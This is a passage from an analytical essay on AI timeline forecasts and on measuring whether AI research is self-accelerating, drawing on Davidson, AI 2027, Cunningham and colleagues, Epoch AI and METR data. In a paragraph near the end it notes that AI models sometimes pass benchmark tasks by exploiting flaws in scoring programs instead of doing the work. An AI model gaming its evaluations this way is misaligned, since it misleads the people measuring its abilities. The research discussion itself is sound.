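Crox then reran Davidson's model with the newer figures, and the date moved to 2030. A rough calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. An increase in effective compute that takes 33 years at 3.6-fold growth a year takes about 18 at 10.7-fold, which would move Cotra's date from 2053 to 2038 without any loop. The same adjustment moves Davidson's date from 2043 to about 2032. The loops therefore bring the date forward by ten years at the old growth rate but only five or six at the new one.

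The evidence up to 2025 suggests that the forecasts used a sound equation with a wrong number in it. A loop that they left out could also have caused the faster growth. The investment loop, for example, would have contributed if early successes had attracted far more money than expected, but Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending. Alexander also judges that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have an effect when he was writing.

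Forecast dates depend on how much effective compute automation is assumed to need, as well as on growth rates. Another update of Davidson's model changed its inputs in two steps. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The update then lowered the estimate of the effective compute required, based on what AI could already do in 2024. This second step moved the date to late 2028 and accounted for about half of the total change.

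Some critics think Alexander is too lenient toward the method. They see the new practice of letting models reason for longer before answering as the kind of shift that could upset a forecast based on training compute, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the report, had predicted. They also object to the anchors. One is the total computation done by animals over the course of evolution, most of it by nematode worms, and the critics doubt the other results of a method that produces such numbers. Defenders answer that longer reasoning gave a one-off boost, because it soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander adds that removing the strangest anchors barely changes the date.

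The critics are right that a corrected date of 2030 doesn't vindicate the report. AGI has not arrived, so Alexander can only compare 2030 with what other forecasters now expect. The growth figures are a better test because they measure what has already happened. They show that a forecast can be decades too late even when a missing loop isn't the main cause, and that adding the loop would have corrected only part of the error.

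### A loop that was too strong

The opposite mistake occurred in the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code and published a long critique.

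One of titotal's criticisms concerned the model's research loop, which multiplied the speed of progress by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. When titotal ran the equation backwards, the factor for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that researchers worked more slowly that year than they would have without AI. In one version of the model, switching the loop off delayed the forecast's median date by about four years.

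The forecasters agreed that this was a bug and paid titotal $500. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. The forecasters had meant to average only the extra speed from AI, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87, so research in the model ran more than 60% faster at that point than it should have. Correcting this alone delayed the median by nine months. Together with fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

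The larger dispute was about the shape of the time-horizon trend. In one of the model's main versions, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, before any help from AI. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together add up to a finite time:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another critic cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doublings are supposed to get easier only as AI becomes more capable. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't justify the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

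titotal drew six curves through or near the 11 available data points to show how many different forecasts could fit them. The curves predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and accepted that many futures fit the past data. They defended their accelerating curve with a different argument, that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards.

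That argument is a weaker guide to dates than it looks. A reader of AI Futures Project's later forecast pointed out that an AI with a time horizon of about ten years, roughly the amount of programming that fits into a career, could outdo any programmer. Steady exponential growth would also reach that horizon. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could become faster than exponential when the horizon is an hour or only when it is a century.

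The two sides still disagree about whether to publish such a model at all. titotal argues that a forecast people might base their lives on needs strong theory or a good match to data, and that this one had neither. The authors reply that people have to make plans that depend on AI's future anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The exchange somewhat supports the authors, since titotal could find the bug only because the model's code was published.

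AI Futures Project's replacement model predicted the superhuman coder five years later than the old model did when it assumed an accelerating trend. The group attributes about two of those years to a weaker research loop before coding is fully automated. Part of that change came from accounting for ideas getting harder to find, which the old model had also left out. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast. In an equation like Kwa's, with β at 0.65, doubling research effort eventually makes algorithms about 2^(1/0.65) ≈ 2.9 times as efficient as they would have been, but growth then returns to its earlier rate. Another year of the delay came from including the computing power that experiments need. The remaining two came from slower assumed growth in computing power and staff, and from new estimates of other parameters.

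## Measuring the strength of the AI research loop

Forecasting models mostly assume a value for how strongly AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate it by splitting the loop into three links that researchers can study separately.

### The three links

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing power for experiments. As in Epoch AI's equation for software research, the growth rate of A is proportional to

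A^(−β) · R^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra effort helps. Suppose that 1% more capability raises research effort by r%, and that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by c%. Then 1% more efficiency raises research effort by rc%, and the total elasticity is

E = 1 − β + λrc

E exceeds 1 when λrc exceeds β, and dividing by β gives Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

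(λ/β) · r · c > 1

The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research. The product crosses 1 exactly when E does, but they otherwise differ. For example, if the product is 0.56 and β is 0.65, E is 0.71.

### The return to research from two growth rates

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. Taking the logarithm of the growth equation and differentiating gives

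rate of change of ln(g_A) = λ·g_R − β·g_A

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so

λ/β = g_A / g_R

This shortcut fails when the growth rate of efficiency is changing, as it would if the research loop were strengthening. Suppose the true return is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. Effort then starts growing ninefold a year. Efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so the shortcut gives 0.5 at first, 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two. An analyst would wrongly conclude that returns had fallen.

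Research effort is also hard to add up. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. Staff at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and computing power about 3.3-fold, so they use threefold a year for the total. They leave out the computing power that labs spend on running AI researchers, because nobody outside the labs knows how much that costs. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But if this coding ended at a few percent of research spending, it added only a few percent to research effort.

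### How the calibration reaches 0.56

For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate from 2024 that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Dividing its log growth rate by that of research effort, which also triples each year, gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. They define capability as e raised to the index, so one point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Across models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points, which makes c about 6.5 if better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. The condition becomes

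1 × r × 6.5 > 1

and holds when r is above about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

No study measures r directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives about 0.09 per point, below the threshold of 0.15. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives an r of 0.56. For r to reach 1 over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

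The survey and the index score refer to different models, so the fourfold uplift may not correspond to the 16 points. But the result is far enough below 1 that a mismatch of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion.

A loop with a product of 0.56 is still strong. When outside inputs grow steadily, the product acts like a loop gain, and efficiency eventually grows 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. A model that calculates progress from staff and computing power alone could therefore forecast a date that is much too late, even though the loop can't sustain acceleration by itself.

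### What would reverse the verdict

With r and c unchanged, a return to research above about 1.8 would raise the product above 1. A return that high is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency across all stages of development grows tenfold a year. If research effort grows threefold over the same period, the return is ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

The table applies the paper's formula to other inputs. The paper only compares the 0.09 with the threshold of 0.15 and doesn't include any of the products, including the 0.56. The second row assumes that researchers' work accounts for a third of research effort, in line with an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

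| Uplift over 16 index points | Product if the return is 1 | Product if the return is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all research effort | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Fourfold, for human work only | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Twofold, for all research effort | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4-fold, for all research effort | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also applies to people's tasks, whereas much of AI research is waiting for experiments to run.

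Tenfold growth in efficiency a year also fits badly with a c of 6.5. It would add 6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points a year to the index even if training compute stayed flat. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add another 9 or 10 points. But the index rose only 16 points between the two Claude models, over more than a year. If efficiency grew that fast, either training compute hardly grew or c was lower than 6.5. With c at 4, the 1.18 in the table drops to 0.73.

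The best argument against the verdict is that 0.56 is an average over the whole period. Suppose AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The total increase is still fourfold, but each of the last four points raised the natural log of effort by ln 2 / 4 ≈ 0.17, which gives a current product of 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues agree that r has probably been rising. Their calculation is good evidence that acceleration was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about whether it was self-sustaining by the end.

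### How much AI speeds up people's work

The most careful study of uplift found that AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

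The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards, and judged that the trial's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

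The slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026, because the tools have improved so much and the developers already knew their projects unusually well. The error in their self-assessment is more relevant, because most later evidence is self-reported. They overestimated their speed with AI, relative to working without it, by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, but if they did, their fourfold uplift was really about 2.7-fold and the product is 0.40.

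Technical workers surveyed by METR in May 2026 reported gains ranging from 1.4-fold to twofold. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains in such surveys hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. A constant bias in self-reports wouldn't affect the trend, but the bias may have grown if people have become more enthusiastic about AI or started to count work they wouldn't have done without it.

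In another study, from July 2026, METR tested AI agents on research itself by having them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model, so it is weak evidence about research at a large lab. But it suggests that running the same agents for longer won't make up for the abilities they lack.

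### Why AI's share of the code is not a speed-up

Labs often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026).

The same 75% is compatible with very different speed-ups. If AI did 75% of all the work in no time, and people spent all their time on the rest, the work would go four times as fast. But if coding takes 30% of the time on a project, and planning, testing and meetings take the rest, doing 75% of the coding in no time saves 22.5% of the total. The project then goes 1.29 times as fast. If checking the AI's code adds back a tenth of the original time, the speed-up falls to 1.14 times.

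Checking does seem to take longer. *Vibe Coding* describes records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than individual output, so some of the individual speed-up never reaches the finished product.

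Another problem with counting lines of code is that people write more code when AI makes it easier to write. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the uplift its staff reported in the survey. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends measuring the time from request to delivery and the rate of defects instead. For AI research, the equivalent would be measuring how much less computing power it takes to train a model to the same standard.

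The share of research tasks that AI does is closer to what the condition requires than the share of code it writes, but researchers would still have to convert that share into a speedup. To do so, they would need to know how long those tasks took before, how long they take now, and whether the remaining tasks limit the overall pace of research.

### Returns to research in other kinds of software

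If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, as in Epoch AI's model, r × c would be 1, compared with 0.56 in the calibration. The strength of the loop would then depend entirely on the return to research.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each change makes it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and uses the number of tests the developers ran as a measure of effort. It estimates a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just over one standard error below 1, but more than six below the 1.8 that would reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion.

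For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for each and measured research effort by counting paper authors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the central estimates: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. All are above 1, but none significantly so; the range for image recognition, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4. Some are also based on the wrong quantity for this purpose. The reinforcement learning estimate is based on how much data a program needs, which doesn't determine how many copies of it can run.

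Forethought then adjusts these numbers by judgement. Techniques applied after the main training could as much as double the return, and so could improvements that make AI smarter as well as cheaper. Forethought's best guess is therefore 1 to 4. It lowers this to 0.5 to 2 if computing power is held fixed, because past software research had ever more computers to experiment with.

The range of 1 to 4 already includes a bonus for smarter AI, which r and c are supposed to capture in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. Putting the range straight into the formula would therefore count part of that effect twice. The chess estimate avoids this problem, but a chess program costs far less to test than a frontier model.

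### Can AI labour replace computing power?

If AI supplies a hundred times as much research labour but computing power for experiments stays fixed, the effect on research progress depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce computing power, but when it is below 1, the shortage of computing power increasingly limits progress.

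If both inputs are equally important at the start, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort about 35-fold when σ is 2.58, tenfold when σ is 1, not quite twofold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is 0.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how much computing power per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If labs raise computing power per employee by more than 1% when its relative price falls by 1%, σ is above 1.

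The two models of research give opposite answers. In the first, research uses raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. In the second, research needs experiments nearly as large as the lab's biggest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that a single experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

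Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points, one for each lab in each year, and their staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople. Worst of all, they had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model therefore has training compute on both sides of its equation, and it assumes that the number of large experiments a lab can run is constant. They warn that the second model's result in particular could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

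The choice between the models matters more than the exact value of σ. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI labour can keep finding improvements. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If researchers must run experiments near the frontier scale, r falls towards zero once AI labour is plentiful, however capable the AI is.

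### Algorithms that need large training runs

The third link has a similar weakness. Setting c at 6.5 assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others in which training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may help only when training compute also grows, so c could fall well below 6.5 if compute stopped growing.

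Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because labs kept paying for larger runs. If computing power were fixed, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Past data can't settle this, because no leading lab has yet gone for long without increasing its computing power.

The index may also measure the wrong abilities. The loop depends on AI being good at research, and AI could improve at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while its other abilities lag behind. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster without a matching acceleration in AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy.

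### Adding investment and computing power

The condition discussed so far applies when money and computing power are fixed. In the NBER working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) show how to combine loops that run through several stocks.

Suppose that 1% more software or computing power speeds up that stock's own improvement by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither stock could accelerate alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both rise by 1%, each improves 1.1% faster, so together they accelerate. When the effects are less symmetrical, the two accelerate together if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities is above 1.

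Cunningham and colleagues use this method to add the investment loop. Let y be the percentage by which 1% more capability raises the money available for computers, and k the share of research spending that goes on computing power. Leaving out data, the condition becomes

(λ/β)·r·c + y·c + (λ/β)·k·y·c > 1

The first term is the research loop. The second covers spending on larger training runs, and the third covers spending on more experiments and AI researchers.

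This version comes without numbers, but a rough calculation is possible. With a return of 1, c at 6.5 and k at two thirds, the extra terms add up to 10.8y. The research loop supplies 0.56, so the total reaches 1 when y is only about 0.04, or 4% more money for each index point. Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year. A threefold rise over 16 points is about 7% a point, which would bring the total to 1.3. With the research loop at 0.19, the value for human work only, the total would be 0.93.

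These totals are probably too high. Revenue also grows because customers are still discovering what older models can do, and this loop is slower than the research loop. It also couldn't continue at this strength for long, because an economy that has barely gained from AI can't pay for ever-larger data centres indefinitely. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

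Still, the calculation suggests that the 0.56 applies to the less important of the two loops for some forecasts, especially those that treat computing power as a fixed curve.

### Gain and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same threshold by a different route and adds the time each round takes. His measure is

(gain × share that gets through) / hardening

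The gain is the increase in research productivity from better AI. The share that gets through is the fraction of that gain left after losses to checking, testing and training. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. If the quantity that improves is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, this ratio equals Cunningham and colleagues' product. A value of 0.56 means that each improvement adds enough research to offset 56% of the added difficulty.

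Above 1, a small head start grows from one generation of AI to the next. However much research a lab does, the head start can't grow at a rate faster than

ln(ratio) / delay

where the delay is the time before an improvement returns as better research. With a ratio of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the head start takes at least 1.9 years to double. Cutting the delay to three months halves that. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress in his basic model, but it doesn't change whether the ratio is above 1.

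A lab can therefore progress quickly while its ratio is below 1, and the ratio can rise above 1 some time before anyone notices. Burtsev concludes that a steep capability curve is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

His simulations also show that the loop can speed up progress even if the ratio never reaches the threshold of 1. In one such simulation, a chosen capability level arrives after 21.4 years, compared with 24.0 without the loop. In another, the ratio rises modestly above 1 for a while and the level arrives after 12.9 years. Burtsev chose the loop strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts.

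The loop can also run between companies. If one lab publishes a better training method and others build on it, the ratio for the whole industry can be above 1 even when each lab's own ratio is below 1, just as with software and computing power. Measuring the ratio inside one lab would leave out these effects between labs.

### Experiments that would help

The response of research effort to capability, r, is the least well measured of the three links. A lab could estimate it by randomly assigning researchers an older or a newer model and comparing what they achieve with the same computing budget. This would measure the gain from extra capability, which ordinary uplift studies don't measure because they compare people using AI with people working without it.

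The two models should be several index points apart. If completion times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 between tasks, a trial with 246 tasks, like METR's, would have a standard error of about 13%, so it could hardly detect the 15% threshold for a single point. Over eight points, the threshold implies a 3.4-fold gain and the current estimate only a twofold one, a difference the same trial could easily detect. But a wide gap again gives an average, so labs would need to repeat the trial with later pairs of models to see whether r is rising.

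What the trial measures is as important as its size. A trial that stops when the code is written will overstate r wherever experiments are the bottleneck. It would be better to measure the reduction in computing power needed to reach a fixed score, and to confirm it in a training run that the researchers hadn't used to develop the method.

To find out whether labour can replace computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of each. That is expensive, so they also propose varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

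The survey of managers is the cheapest option and probably the least informative. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Few managers could tell from experience which of those figures is right, yet a hundredfold rise in labour would raise research effort 35-fold at the higher σ and only twofold at the lower. Varying AI labour would be more useful because a lab can run ten or a hundred times as many agents for a few weeks, which it can't do with people.

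Labs could fill some gaps without new experiments by publishing figures they already have. The amount of computing power used to train their models since 2024 would help narrow the estimate of efficiency growth, which now ranges from threefold to tenfold a year. Data on what they spend to run AI researchers, and on how their research budgets divide between people and computers, would improve the estimate of research effort. Testing old and new algorithms at several scales would show how much of the efficiency improvement remains without larger training runs.

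## Looking for acceleration in AI progress data

Only AI companies can run most of the experiments that would measure the research loop directly. Outsiders can look for its effects in published measures of AI capability. But progress can also speed up for other reasons, and a mild acceleration looks much like a straight line at first.

### The test in steps

1. Choose the measure, the start date and the candidate curves before looking at the result. The measure closest to the loop is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Most published series track capability instead.
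2. Fit three curves to the data: a constant rate of progress, a single change of rate, and a rate that rises steadily. A single change suggests a particular event, such as a new training method, while a strengthening loop should produce a steady rise.
3. Fit the curves to the earlier data only and see which best predicts the rest.
4. Subtract the progress that growth in computing power, staff and spending would explain.
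5. Check the order of events. Any acceleration caused by the research loop should come after AI has become useful to researchers, and should strengthen as AI improves.

### A change of rate in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the first three steps to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a coding benchmark. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date, mainly by how well each predicts the following six months.

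On the first three measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning line starts with a jump and rises two to three times as fast as the other. On WeirdML a single straight line did best, though that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on the other three measures, so the comparison is good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence about the shape of the curve since.

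An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two joined lines to the index and put the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. This timing is probably a side effect of the method, because joined lines can approximate a sudden jump only by starting to climb before it. The analysis did not test a smoothly accelerating curve.

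Newer data show little change since then. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, using data from 1 September 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Over the last six months of that period, the record rose at about 15 points a year.

METR's time horizons, by contrast, seem to show acceleration, because the estimated doubling time is shorter when the data start later. The table compares estimates from the original task suite, the enlarged suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the figures Poleg gives from METR's results file up to April 2026.

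| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite (January 2026) | Doubling time, results to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 188 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 129 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | not given |

A single change of rate can produce this pattern. Suppose a quantity doubles every 240 days for four years and then every 90 days for two. Its average doubling time is 154 days over all six years, 114 over the last three and 90 over the last two. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also barely changed between January and April 2026, staying at about four months. This is no evidence of a further speedup, though a correction that METR made in March lowered the newest models' horizons and could have hidden a small one.

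### The same progress on two scales

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends partly on the scale. A time horizon that grows from one hour to two, four and then eight accelerates when measured in hours but rises steadily when measured in doublings. Squaring the index scores would make progress appear to accelerate, and taking their square roots would make it appear to slow.

A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line or straighten a gentle curve, but it cannot create a sudden kink. The 2024 change in the rate of progress is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about gradual acceleration since.

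Epoch AI's index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon are similar scales. Both come from fitting S-shaped curves that relate an AI model's chance of success to a task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long the task takes skilled people, while Epoch AI infers it from the pattern of scores.

The index and METR's time horizons can be compared using models that appear in both datasets. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon in METR's January figures rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, so each point corresponded to a time horizon about 21% longer. At that rate, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 95 days, and 6 points a year means it doubles about every 220 days. These are close to METR's doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and seven months in its original estimate. The time horizon seems to be accelerating while the index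 seems steady mainly because METR's averages cover overlapping periods with different starting dates.

### How long before a bend shows

In the earlier example, a quantity at first doubles every year and, if E is 1.1, reaches 1,000 after 7.2 years. An analyst who measures it eight times a year with a typical error of 20% needs about five and a half years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the bend at the usual 5% significance level. That leaves less than two years of warning before the quantity reaches 1,000. Even with half the error, the analyst needs a little over four years of data.

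AI has been improving much faster than that, so a bend in the trend should be visible sooner. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to nearly ninefold annual growth in effective compute. The 13 record scores scatter around Epoch AI's line by about 1.2 points.

If the loop alone drove this growth and E were 1.1, the index's rise would have sped up from about 12 points a year in September 2024 to about 17 in June 2026. With 13 scores and that much scatter, a test for curvature would detect this acceleration only about one time in five. The chance of detecting it would reach 80% only around the start of 2027, when the index would be rising by about 20 points a year.

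In a curve fitted to the 13 published scores, the rate of progress increases by an estimated 2.6 points per year each year, with a standard error of 2.5. An increase of zero would mean E = 1, and E = 1.1 would give an increase of about 3, so the scores are compatible with both values of E.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, provides one further check. Epoch AI's straight line, fitted before that date, predicts a score of 165.3, while a curve with E = 1.1 fitted to the same scores predicts about 167. Epoch AI later scored Astra at 167. This slightly favours the accelerating curve, but the gap between the two predictions is barely larger than the usual scatter, and Astra's score is well inside the 90% range around the straight line.

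These calculations treat the errors as independent and the scale as exact. In practice, the errors are partly correlated because many models take the same tests, and outside inputs have grown throughout. A straight line on the index is therefore only weak evidence against mild acceleration, but it does count against strong acceleration. An E of 1.3 would have made the line curve much more over the same 21 months.

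### What else could have sped up progress

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the change in 2024. Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and to use more computing power while the model works on a problem. Epoch AI points out that these changes came within a few months of each other, so the data are not enough to separate their effects.

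*METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the speed-up could be temporary. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute, and developers increase it 20-fold a year while total training compute grows fourfold, its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. The share cannot grow fivefold again in the third year because it would exceed 100%. The post predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. A reader replied that the 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3, a model from April 2025. The index had not slowed by June 2026.

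The timing also counts against the research loop as the cause of the 2024 acceleration. AI was giving researchers little measurable help at the time, and even in early 2025 the developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with it. The loop could have contributed to progress since then, but it can hardly have started the acceleration.

More training compute does not explain the change well either. With the conversion above, the extra 8 points a year would require growth in training compute to rise from about 4.5-fold a year to about 15-fold. Subtracting the effect of the usual 4.5-fold growth removes about 10 points a year from the index's gains, which leaves 4 points a year for better algorithms since 2024 and minus 4 before then. Algorithms were not getting worse, so either training compute grew more slowly in the earlier period or the conversion is wrong for it. Until researchers know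 which, they can use the fourth step of the test to rule out a few explanations, but not to reliably estimate how much of the change to attribute to the loop.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI checked its results with scores interpolated between releases. A shorter delay between development and release has a similar effect. If the delay falls from seven months to one over two years, the models released in those two years reflect two and a half years of development, and progress looks 25% faster than it was.

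### Problems with the time-horizon data

METR's January update shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because a different set of tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but the choice of tasks can alter the trend by about as much as many proposed feedback loops would.

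The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and METR timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the rest. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes nine months earlier, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly argues that the trend is visible over several years but is lost in noise over shorter periods.

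Then, in March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If horizons double every 89 days for two years, a 20% cut to the final horizon lengthens the estimated doubling time by only about 4 days. Over the nine months between those two Claude models, the same cut lengthens it from 113 days to 130. An error too small to matter for the long trend can therefore make recent progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration.

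Cheating can have the same effect. An AI model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR removed or revised some tasks partly because they were easy to cheat on. If stronger models find more of these flaws, undetected cheating will make the horizon seem to grow faster. Companies can also train on tasks similar to METR's, even by accident. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the task topics were public and that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025. One wrongly passed task changes the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

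By early 2026 the best models could also do nearly all the tasks used to test them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A separate measure of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning has begun to saturate too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Saturated tests could hide an acceleration just as it starts, so the index is now the better series to watch.

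### Is there a case for a superexponential fit?

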